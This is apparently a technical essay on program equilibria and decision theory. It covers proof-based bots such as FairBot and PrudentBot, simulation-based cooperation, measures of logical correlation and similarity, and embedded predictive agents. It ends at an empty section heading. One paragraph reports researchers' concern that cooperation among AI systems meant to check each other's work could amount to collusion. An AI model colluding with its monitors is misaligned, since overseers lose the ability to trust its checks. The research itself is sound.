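CliqueBot's cooperation is fragile. Suppose two players agree to submit CliqueBot, but one adds a comment to the code and updates the text used for quining to match. Each program now looks for a text that the other doesn't have, so both defect. The same happens if one player writes CliqueBot in Python and the other in C++.

If the player adds the comment but forgets to update the quining text, that player does even worse. The program still checks the opponent's source against the original text, finds a match, and cooperates. The opponent's CliqueBot finds no match because of the comment, so it defects, and the player who added the comment gets 0.

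Giving CliqueBot a list of other programs to accept would require its author to foresee each one and check that it would cooperate in return. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that all the relevant reasoning then happens outside the program.

A more general repair is to accept any program that is provably equivalent to one's own. The two versions of CliqueBot with matching quining texts would fail even this test, because they cooperate with different programs. Both players would have to submit a new program, called EquivBot here, which searches for a proof that the opponent returns the same output as EquivBot on every input and cooperates if it finds one.

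EquivBot is unexploitable if its formal system proves only truths. Any program it cooperates with is then equivalent to it. Such a program treats EquivBot as EquivBot treats itself, so it cooperates.

Two EquivBots written by different people also cooperate, if we ignore limits on proof length. Let P be the statement that the two are equivalent, and suppose P is provable. Then any program provably equivalent to one of them is provably equivalent to the other, so they cooperate with exactly the same programs and P is true. We can formalize this reasoning in the proof system, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. Each EquivBot finds the proof and cooperates.

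But suppose one EquivBot searches proofs of up to a million characters and a second searches proofs of up to a billion. Suppose we also copy the second and add a comment of two million characters, which doesn't affect the copy's output. The second EquivBot can prove that the copy is equivalent to its own program, so it cooperates with the copy. The first defects, because any statement about the copy would exceed its limit. The two EquivBots are therefore not equivalent, and they defect against each other even though they differ only in their search limits.

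EquivBot also defects against any opponent that treats some third program differently than EquivBot does, even if the opponent would have cooperated with EquivBot. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma only needs to know what the opponent will do in this game, and equivalence on every input is a much stricter requirement.

### Cooperating with programs that provably cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

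Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and one might expect both to find no proof and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, without giving any hints, and says that all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

Here is the proof for two FairBots that may have different code. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and let B be the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. As before, □A means that A is provable. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. It therefore also proves:

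1. (□A and □B) → (A and B), by combining the two.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that both cooperate, and each FairBot finds the proof it needs. Two FairBots form a program equilibrium because FairBot is unexploitable, so no program playing against it can get more than 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

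This proof doesn't require the two programs to have the same text or be written in the same language. They can even use different formal systems, provided that both systems can prove everything PA proves, and PA can prove this. For example, two FairBots would still cooperate if one used PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent and the other used PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

FairBots cooperate with each other because finding a proof of cooperation makes them cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines CUPOD, a program that reverses this rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. By the same argument, two CUPODs with high enough proof-search limits prove that they both defect, and therefore defect, even though their rule looks more generous than FairBot's.

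Programs can also act on proofs of if-then statements, which can lead to spurious proofs like those in the $5 and $10 problem. Critch and colleagues expected a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", to cooperate with CooperateBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that DIMCID defects against every program if its search limit is high enough. If DIMCID finds a proof of the statement, it defects, which makes the statement true because its if-part is false. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists whatever the opponent does.

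A related program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It doesn't have this problem, because if it finds a proof, it cooperates, and so its opponent must cooperate too.

### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could have got 3 by defecting. Ken Binmore thought that a rational player should be able to exploit an opponent's mistakes, and FairBot fails by this standard. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if it can prove two things:

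- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. (PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.)

CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates even with DefectBot. The table gives each program's action, then its opponent's action, then the program's payoff.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against a differently written version of itself | Against FairBot |
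|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | D, C: 3 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 | D, D: 1 |
| FairBot | C, C: 2 | D, D: 1 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |
| PrudentBot | D, C: 3 | D, D: 1 | C, C: 2 | C, C: 2 |

PrudentBot needs the stronger system, PA+1, to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but it can't rule out also proving that DefectBot cooperates, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. PA+1 can rule this out. PA can prove that PA+1 has a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and therefore that FairBot passes this part of the test. Whether PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot then depends only on whether PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and the argument for two FairBots applies again. If PrudentBot used PA for both proofs, it would not cooperate even with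 itself.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* studies *modal agents*, whose actions depend only on which statements about their opponents' behaviour are provable. It shows that a modal agent that does not consider how its opponent treats third programs can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot. An algorithm can work out how any two modal agents will play, even though the agents search infinitely many proofs.

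No program, including PrudentBot, is the best choice against every opponent. Duclaux and colleagues include opponents that cooperate with every program except one they name. Whatever program a player chooses, someone could submit an opponent that punishes exactly that choice.

### Searches with a length limit

FairBot as defined above isn't a program, because no program can determine in every case whether PA proves a given statement. Critch therefore studies FairBot_k, which checks only proofs of up to k characters. If k is too small, FairBot_k can't even prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so it defects against everyone.

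For two copies of FairBot_k to cooperate, there must be a proof of at most k characters that they do. The ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't say how long the proof is, so Critch proves a bounded version. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □ₙ mean "provable in at most n characters". Suppose that the formal system proves

□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for every k,

where f is a computable function that grows fast enough. Then there is some threshold such that the system proves p(k) for every k above it.

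Let p(k) be the statement that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. One general proof in the system covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing k down, which takes about as many characters as k has digits. When k is large enough, the resulting proof has fewer than k characters, so both programs find it.

Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs. Each program cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(length of the opponent's code) characters that its opponent cooperates. G allows longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer. If G grows fast enough and the proof system is reasonably efficient, any two such programs cooperate once both have a large enough k.

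Nobody has worked out how large k must be. Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI Safety* and asks whether the threshold grows only polynomially with the length of the programs' descriptions. The programs in Critch and colleagues' examples try every string in alphabetical order, which is impractical even for a modest k, but Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold also for programs that search more efficiently.

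PrudentBot's search is harder to limit. PrudentBot needs a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and a bounded FairBot defects there only because its own search fails. That failure may take more than k characters to prove. Duclaux and colleagues show that this happens with a program that looks for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the proof system proves only truths, the search must fail, so the program defects. A short proof that the search fails would also give a short proof that the program defects, which the search would have found.

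Duclaux and colleagues study a bounded PrudentBot that uses the same length limit, k, for both proofs. They can't determine whether it cooperates with itself or with a bounded FairBot. If it cooperates with either, their formal system must have a proof of about k symbols that no proof of about k symbols leads to a contradiction in that system, and nobody knows whether such short proofs exist. Giving the test against DefectBot a limit exponentially larger than k should work, because a proof could then check every string that the opponent's search would have tried. However, this would make an already impractical search far longer.

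### Simulating the opponent

A program could also find out what its opponent does by running it. The difficulty is that two programs that run each other never finish. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a way around this, called ε-grounded FairBot:

```python
def grounded_fair_bot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent, my_source)
```

It cooperates at once with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it, and copies the result.

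When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. Each level has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the probability that the chain contains at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 if ε is 0.1 and 99 if ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates and every other program copies it, so both players cooperate.

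To see whether an opponent could gain by defecting, suppose it cooperates with probability q when it plays against this program. The program then cooperates with probability p = ε + (1 − ε)q, and the opponent's expected payoff is

1 + 2p − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is less than 1/2, this is highest when q is 1, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. (In his 2022 note, Oesterheld uses slightly different payoffs, for which the limit is 2/3.) The opponent can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

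Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε on average. If ε is 0.01, DefectBot gets 1.02, much less than the 2 it could have got by cooperating.

Oesterheld shows that the simulating program and the proof-based programs also cooperate with each other. Let B be the statement that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based FairBot. If B is provable, the proof-based FairBot cooperates, and so does ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates at once or copies the proof-based FairBot's move. So PA proves □B → B. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves B, and both programs cooperate.

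CIMCIC also cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot. PrudentBot doesn't, because ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot's test to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the modified PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate. Any two of these four programs then form an equilibrium in which both cooperate, while CliqueBot and each of the four defect against each other.

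Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation because one can run a large neural network even though it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. Oesterheld had earlier argued that simulation also takes less computation than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues disputed this in 2022, saying that proof searches could be more efficient than mutual simulation if programs first try to prove the statements that would resolve the circular reasoning between them.

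### More than two players

The simulating program doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This is more than one if ε is less than 1/2, so the number of simulations may grow forever.

A program that simulates just one randomly chosen opponent can fail, as an example from Cooper and colleagues shows. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can only take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects and player 1 punishes it by taking 3, player 2 still gets 8, so player 1 alone can't deter it. If player 3 also defects in response, player 2 gets only 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player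 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs on the same sequence with some numbers removed from the start. The count is lower in each simulation, so the simulations end. By varying how many numbers it removes, the program can reconstruct a history of play, as if the players had met repeatedly, and find which one defected first. A simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated.

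With this shared randomness, simulation-based programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff. This is nearly the whole range in Tennenholtz's theorem, and it also includes some payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. The programs halt with probability 1, but when ε is small their expected running time is infinite by default, because the number of simulations grows exponentially.

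Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. These programs can still achieve cooperation in the three-player example. More generally, the paper's folk theorem covers games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. For other games, nobody knows exactly which payoffs these programs can achieve.

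### Machine-checked proofs and experiments

Proofs about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, as the DIMCID example shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore formalised the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Levine cites this work as a machine-checked version of the argument that such programs cooperate. The formalisation is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it over about two months. Readers who trust Lean and the logic library used in the formalisation don't need to trust those agents, but they do need to check that ten basic definitions match the intended concepts.

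The formalisation covers twelve programs, which make 78 pairs, counting each program paired with itself. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome for 69 pairs, assuming high enough search limits. The outcomes of the other nine depend on the open question about short proofs of consistency.

One of the 69 had been an open problem: what happens when a bounded FairBot meets CUPOD. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code of either program gives the code of the other. In the formal system that Duclaux and colleagues built, making the same swap in any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. So their proof searches succeed or fail together, and the programs take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

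They then used the outcomes to simulate a population of eight programs. Each program scored 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Programs met at random, and those that scored above average became more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. The bounded FairBot survived every time, and in 955 runs it shared the population with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. For their wider collection, they also drew on a tournament between programs that could see each other's source code, whose results Alex Mennen posted on LessWrong in 2013.

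CooperateBot survives in these populations because FairBot cooperates with it, but this can leave a population vulnerable to DefectBot. In a population of only FairBots and CooperateBots, a new DefectBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and nothing from each FairBot, so it averages more than 2 if CooperateBots make up more than two thirds of the population. PrudentBot would not let CooperateBot spread this way, which is a reason to prefer PrudentBot even for someone who doesn't care about exploiting mistakes.

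The result also depends on which programs take part. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one named opponent, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. For two pairs of programs, they had to assume an answer to the open question about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, the figure for the original eight programs was 95.9%. They chose these programs by hand and never ran the proof searches, which would take far too long. They study cooperation partly because they worry that, among AI systems meant to check each other's work, it could mean collusion.

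Language models can play program games without formal proofs. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues give a language model the opponent's source code and ask it to write a program that responds well. They run the program, tell the model how much the program earned and whether it passed tests for programming errors, and have the model revise it. The players take turns updating their programs this way. According to Lin and colleagues, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who presented a study of language models in such games at NeurIPS 2025, were the first to use language models as approximate readers of other programs' code.

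Lin and colleagues report that their method solves several standard coordination games, as well as a task in which agents move around a grid and collect food together. Most of these tasks require finding a good joint plan, so they only weakly test whether programs written this way would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. FairBot cannot be exploited because its formal system proves only true statements. A program that relies on a language model to read its opponent's code has no such guarantee, because the model can misread the code.

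## Programs that are similar but not equivalent

When an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its exact copy, both make the same choice. Most programs it could meet are less like it than that. One might be an earlier version of the agent, or share only part of its code. Suppose the other program's choice matches the agent's with probability r, whichever act the agent chooses. The expected utilities are then:

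- Cooperate: 2r + 0(1 − r) = 2r
- Defect: 1r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r

Cooperating is better only if r, the probability that the opponent's action matches the agent's, is greater than 3/4. So the agent should cooperate with Soares and Fallenstein's opponent, which matches it 80% of the time, but not with one that matches it 70% of the time. This calculation assumes that the agent accepts the matching premise. An agent using CDT defects even if r is 1.

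Past matches between two programs may be a poor guide to r. Suppose each cooperates in 95% of its games, for unrelated reasons. They match about 90% of the time, but the other program is just as likely to cooperate when the agent defects, so the agent does better by defecting. To allow for this, let p be the probability that the other program cooperates if the agent cooperates, and q the probability that it cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 1 + 2q, so the agent should cooperate only if p − q is greater than 1/2.

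These probabilities are easy to find if the agent thinks the other program is equivalent to itself with probability c and unrelated to itself otherwise. Then p − q = c, so the agent should cooperate if the other program is more likely than not to be equivalent. But this doesn't cover a program that differs from the agent by one line of code. Such a program is certainly not equivalent, yet it may return the same output in nearly every situation.

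The *logical correlation* between two computations is how much a reasoner who knows neither output would learn about one from seeing the other. Demski and Garrabrant raise the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies, and that its control drops off sharply as logical correlation decreases. They ask how this would work.

### Comparing how two programs run

The blogger niplav quotes this passage in *Logical Correlation*, a post that tries to measure how similarly two programs compute their outputs. The post describes an opponent that returns the same outputs as the agent but for completely different reasons, so a slight change in the input would make its output very different. Intuitively, an agent has little control over such an opponent.

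The proposed formula compares two programs on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that works by changing symbols on a tape. Let o₁ and o₂ be the final tapes, which serve as the outputs. Let l₁ and l₂ be the numbers of steps the programs take, and t₁[i] and t₂[i] their tapes after step i. The score is

d(o₁, o₂) + 1 − exp(−Σ γᵏ d(t₁[l₁ − k], t₂[l₂ − k])),

where k runs from 1 to the number of steps in the shorter run. Here d is some measure of distance between two strings, and γ gives less weight to steps further from the end. A program has a score of 0 with itself, and a lower score means a higher logical correlation.

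Take three programs that use a two-cell tape. The right-hand cell ends up holding the program's choice, 1 for "cooperate" or 0 for "defect".

| Program | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-first | 00 | 10 | 11 | Cooperate |
| Right-first | 00 | 01 | 11 | Cooperate |
| Half-done | 00 | 10 | 10 | Defect |

Let d be the number of cells that differ, and let γ be ½. Left-first and Right-first have the same output, but their tapes differ in two cells one step earlier. The sum is therefore ½ × 2 = 1, and the score is 0 + 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. Left-first and Half-done have the same tape until the last step, when the tapes differ in one cell, so their sum is 0 and the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

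Left-first is closer to Right-first than to Half-done, even though it does exactly what Half-done does until the last step. This is because differences along the way always add less than 1 to the score in total, while any difference in the output adds at least 1.

The formula gives an awkward result when one program runs another and then flips every bit of its output. As niplav notes, the original program seems to have more control over the flipped output than over a program that reaches the original's output by an unrelated method, but the formula ranks them the other way round. A commenter asked why logical correlation should be a distance at all, since ordinary correlation can be positive, negative or zero.

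Right-first is also Left-first's mirror image, and niplav thinks a program and its mirror image should have a very high logical correlation. A more complicated formula therefore measures how much each cell influences a chosen output bit at each step, then compares these influences after rearranging the cells of one tape to match the other as closely as possible. But niplav considers this too permissive, because rearranging cells can also make quite different programs look alike. The new formula also still gives a low correlation to two programs that compute the same two halves of an output in opposite orders.

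Both formulas depend heavily on choices made by whoever applies them. In the example above, the score for Left-first and Right-first falls to 0.18 if γ is 0.1 and rises to 0.83 if γ is 0.9. On a machine that could write both cells in one step, the two programs might not differ at all. The agent also can't work out r from the score alone, so a score of 0.63 is compatible with either cooperating or defecting.

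A more basic problem is that an agent has to run both programs to the end to use either formula. By then it knows what both return and has nothing left to decide. Ideally, niplav would like to compute logical correlation without running the programs.

One alternative in the post is to start both programs on many different tapes and measure how much information one program's history gives about the other's. niplav finds this elegant and would not be surprised if it were the right definition. But it requires many runs and a choice of which starting tapes to use and how often. It also can't compare two constant programs as they stand, because they have no input to vary.

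Another commenter rejects the idea of programs controlling each other. They think two different programs can coordinate by agreeing to follow the same third program, which works like a contract. If each program returns whatever the contract returns, their outputs match even if they have little else in common. The agent then needs to know only that both will follow the contract, not how similar they are overall.

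### What one output tells a predictor about another

A different approach starts with uncertainty about both outputs. In *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, TsviBT (2016) considers a *predictor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the outputs of computations, given a list K of known outputs. A computation X is informative about another computation Y if adding X's output to K changes the predictor's probabilities for Y. One way to measure the change is by how much the predictor's uncertainty falls.

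Suppose X and Y are difficult, unrelated computations that each return 0 or 1, and the predictor gives each value a probability of 1/2. A third computation, Z, runs both and returns 1 if their outputs differ. In ordinary probability theory, learning only Y's output leaves the probability that Z returns 1 at 1/2. But a predictor that knows Y's output can spend all its time on X, and might then predict Z correctly with 80% confidence. TsviBT considers this desirable, because knowing Y helps to work out Z.

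This approach gives probabilities, which the calculation of p and q requires. With a good enough predictor, it could also reveal a link between two programs with very different code. TsviBT had other uses in mind, such as finding parts of two models of the world that do the same work, and doubts that the idea works as stated.

The main difficulty is that the result depends on how much time the predictor has. A predictor with too little time won't detect that two programs are related. If it has enough time to compute Y directly, nothing else is informative about Y, not even the output of an exact copy. A longer list K makes this worse, because the predictor needs more time just to read it, and that may be enough time to compute Y.

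Some dependence on the predictor seems right to me, since an agent has to act on its own probabilities. But an agent shouldn't lose its reason to cooperate with a copy just because it gets better at predicting the copy. The *agent simulates predictor* problem arises similarly when an agent works out the prediction and then ignores the link between that prediction and its own choice.

An agent X also needs probabilities for what the other program, Y, does given each of X's possible outputs, only one of which X will actually produce. TsviBT warns that a predictor may not respond sensibly to a false output. It might treat the strange output as evidence that X has nothing to do with Y after all. The agent would then find no link to its copy when considering an act it is not going to take.

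### When players see only a similarity score

Players can also cooperate if they are told how similar they are, without working out logical correlations themselves. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues study a variant of program games in which each player submits a policy for playing an ordinary game. Each policy receives a number indicating how different the two policies are, but not the other's code, and chooses an action based on that number. A mediator might provide the number, or the agents might be able to see that their policies come from the same code base.

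In the simplest example, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma picks a threshold for their policy, which cooperates if the number it receives is at or below that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently for each policy. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, each policy receives 1/4 plus its noise, so the first cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

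If both players choose 1, the thresholds are the same and both always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers their threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2. Both policies now see x plus noise. The player who switched cooperates only if the noise is at most 1 − 2x, so with probability 1 − 2x. The other cooperates with probability 1 − x. Each player gets 2 whenever the other cooperates, plus 1 whenever they themselves defect, so the player who switched now gets

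2(1 − x) + 2x = 2.

This is what they got before, so they gain nothing by switching. A player who chooses a threshold above 1 does worse, because their policy still always cooperates while the other sometimes defects. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to choose 1. A player who lowers their threshold reduces the other player's cooperation by half as much as their own, just as p − q is 1/2 when the agent is indifferent. In the paper's example, mutual cooperation is worth 3 and exploiting a cooperator is worth 4. A player who lowers their threshold then gets 3 − x and is worse off.

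As in other program games, CDT can recommend submitting a policy that cooperates. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this an advantage of taking the players' perspective, because it avoids the dispute over what an agent should do against its copy.

Cooperation isn't guaranteed, however. With this noise, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, and so is any pair of thresholds at or below 0, with which both players always defect. If the noise instead follows a normal distribution and the payoffs are those used here, both players must choose the same threshold in equilibrium, and it can't be above the noise's most likely value. Each player can therefore cooperate at most half the time.

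Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's for other ways of measuring difference. Any outcome that gives each player at least their minimax payoff is an equilibrium under some measure of difference, even if the policies receive only a 0 or a 1. The measure gives a 0 when the two policies are exactly the intended pair and a 1 otherwise. This replaces the comparison of texts in Tennenholtz's proof.

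That measure may have little to do with similarity. It can support an outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates two thirds of the time. It then classifies the two policies as similar, although they act differently, and two copies of one of them as different.

A further theorem rules out such unequal outcomes under some conditions. The game and the measure must both treat the two players alike, and each player's action must contribute separately to the game's payoffs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. No policy may look more similar to a given policy than a copy of it does. A player must also be able to play any strategy while submitting a policy that looks as different as possible from the other player's. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if it is at least as good for both as every other equilibrium, or if it can't be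 improved for one without harming the other. The proof uses the fact that a player who gets less than the other could do better by copying the other's policy.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which each action is itself a function the network has to learn. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The two networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they ended up close to mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26.

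In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught the networks to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when it was large. After the networks had adjusted to each other, 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs were usually very close.

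This shows that networks can learn to use a similarity score, given some help. But they cooperated almost fully after the first stage and then partly unlearned this behaviour. A network trained to tell its copy from random opponents may also fail to recognise an uncooperative opponent that has been through training. The researchers supplied the score, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent could work out how similar an opponent is.

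### Agents that predict their own actions

Later work has tried to do without a given score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had agents infer whether others have a similar utility function, and proposes a more general framework in which an agent learns about other agents partly by observing its own actions.

The agent considers many possible *universes*. Each universe assigns a probability to every history of the agent's actions and *percepts* (its observations and rewards), so it describes the agent as well as its surroundings. The agent starts with a prior probability for each universe and updates it by Bayes' rule after each percept and each of its own actions. If the agent thinks it may be in a universe with a copy of itself, its own actions are evidence about what the copy does.

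Averaging over the universes gives the probability of the agent's next action given the history so far, called the *self-model*, and the probability of the next percept given the history and that action. A policy is an *embedded best response* if it has the highest expected reward under the percept predictions. This is a form of EDT, because the agent treats its action as evidence about which universe it is in. A CDT agent would update its beliefs about universes only on percepts.

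The framework also has a measure of similarity. Let π be the agent's policy and ν its environment, which may contain other agents, and let w be the prior probability. The *degree of functional similarity* in a universe that combines the two is

log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))].

The degree of similarity is positive if the agent considers the combination of policy and environment more likely than it would be if the two were independent. Suppose that each of two players either always cooperates or always defects, with equal probability, and that they match with probability 0.8. Both players cooperate with probability 0.4, compared with 0.25 if they were independent, so the degree of similarity when both cooperate is log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. When they don't match, it is about −1.32 bits. The probability-weighted average is about 0.28 bits.

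The average would also be 0.28 bits if the players matched with probability 0.2. So this measure, unlike niplav's first formula, detects a link to a program that usually does the opposite. But the agent can't decide whether to cooperate from the average alone, so it needs the conditional probabilities. If the degree of similarity is zero in every universe, the agent behaves like an ordinary agent that keeps its beliefs about itself and its environment separate.

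The main results rest on two assumptions:

- *Grain of truth*: the agent's mixture of universes gives enough weight to the true universe. It is sufficient that the true universe is among those it considers, with a positive prior probability. Since the true universe contains the agent, this includes a correct description of the agent's own behaviour.
- *Grain of uncertainty*: the agent gives some probability to every possible history and action. This means it can always condition on an act, even one it is very unlikely to take. Including a universe in which everything happens at random is enough.

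Under these assumptions, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. If several such agents play a game repeatedly and see each other's actions, they come arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is an equilibrium of this kind if each player believes the other will cooperate exactly when it does itself.

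*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows how agents could come to believe this. Two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that they are identical, so each assigns prior probability α to the other being a copy and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same set of policies. In the first round p − q = α, so they cooperate at once if α > 1/2.

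If α is lower, they both defect at first, but each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a policy drawn from the set would have defected in every round so far. The probability of a copy is then α / (α + (1 − α)m). For example, if α is 0.2 and m falls as shown, the agents defect three times and then start to cooperate:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability of a copy | Next choice |
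|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

From then on, they always cooperate. But if 30% of the prior probability goes to policies that always defect against a defector, m never falls below 0.3, the probability of a copy never rises above about 0.45, and the agents defect forever. The agents are identical to each other in both cases, so whether they cooperate depends only on their priors.

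The paper argues for a high α on grounds of simplicity. A universe with two identical agents has a much shorter description than one with two different agents of similar complexity, because the description needs to specify the agent only once. The paper proves that if the prior favours universes that short programs can generate, the average degree of functional similarity is always positive. But that average may be too low for cooperation in a single game. Program length also depends on the programming language, and a language with a short command for copying an agent would give copies a higher prior probability.

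The grain of truth condition is also hard to satisfy, because a set of universes that contains the agent must include an agent that reasons about that same set. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that suitable sets exist, using either reflective oracles or a new kind of idealised predictor that can consistently predict agents that use it. The proof needs an extra condition to extend the results to agents that look only a fixed number of steps ahead and use their self-model to predict what they will do afterwards, and that condition fails for the simplicity-based prior. Agents that look further and further ahead over time don't need this extra condition.

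Because these agents follow EDT, they respond to any correlation between their policy and their environment, whatever explains it. The paper acknowledges that its measure of functional similarity can be positive even when no two agents are similar. A correlation between a smoker's policy and a lesion that causes cancer would count too, although FDT would ignore it.

Correct predictions also don't guarantee good choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* considers a more general setting, where agents may not know how their rewards arise or see everything the others do. It proves that any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent that wrongly believes any departure from its current policy would be disastrous will never depart from it, and so will never discover that the belief is false.

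## Which processes in the world count as running the agent

An agent that has the source code of its whole world can look for links to its own output by proving things about that code, but an agent surrounded by real computers, brains and rocks doesn't have such code. Under FDT, as Levinstein and Soares describe it, the agent supposes that if its own decision algorithm returned something different, so would every other instantiation of that algorithm. The agent therefore has to know which physical processes instantiate its algorithm, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact about which ones do.

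### Whether a rock runs every program

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object *implements*, or runs, every program of a certain simple kind. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir compares this with John Searle's 1992 claim that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar.

Putnam's argument is about *finite-state automata*. Such a machine has a limited number of possible states and a rule that fixes which state follows which. An object implements the automaton if we can pair physical states of the object with states of the automaton so that the physical changes mirror the rule. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for a rock and an automaton that alternates between states A and B:

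1. Take the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its exact physical condition never repeats, because changing radiation from its surroundings constantly affects it.
2. Divide the time into seven one-minute intervals. Let s₁ be the set of all conditions the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on up to s₇.
3. Say that the rock is in state A whenever its condition belongs to s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state B whenever it belongs to s₂, s₄ or s₆.

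The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. With different labels, the rock's states over the same seven minutes would match the steps of any other automaton. A deterministic program with limited memory and no input is an automaton of this kind, so by this standard the rock also runs agent().

### Requiring the right counterfactuals

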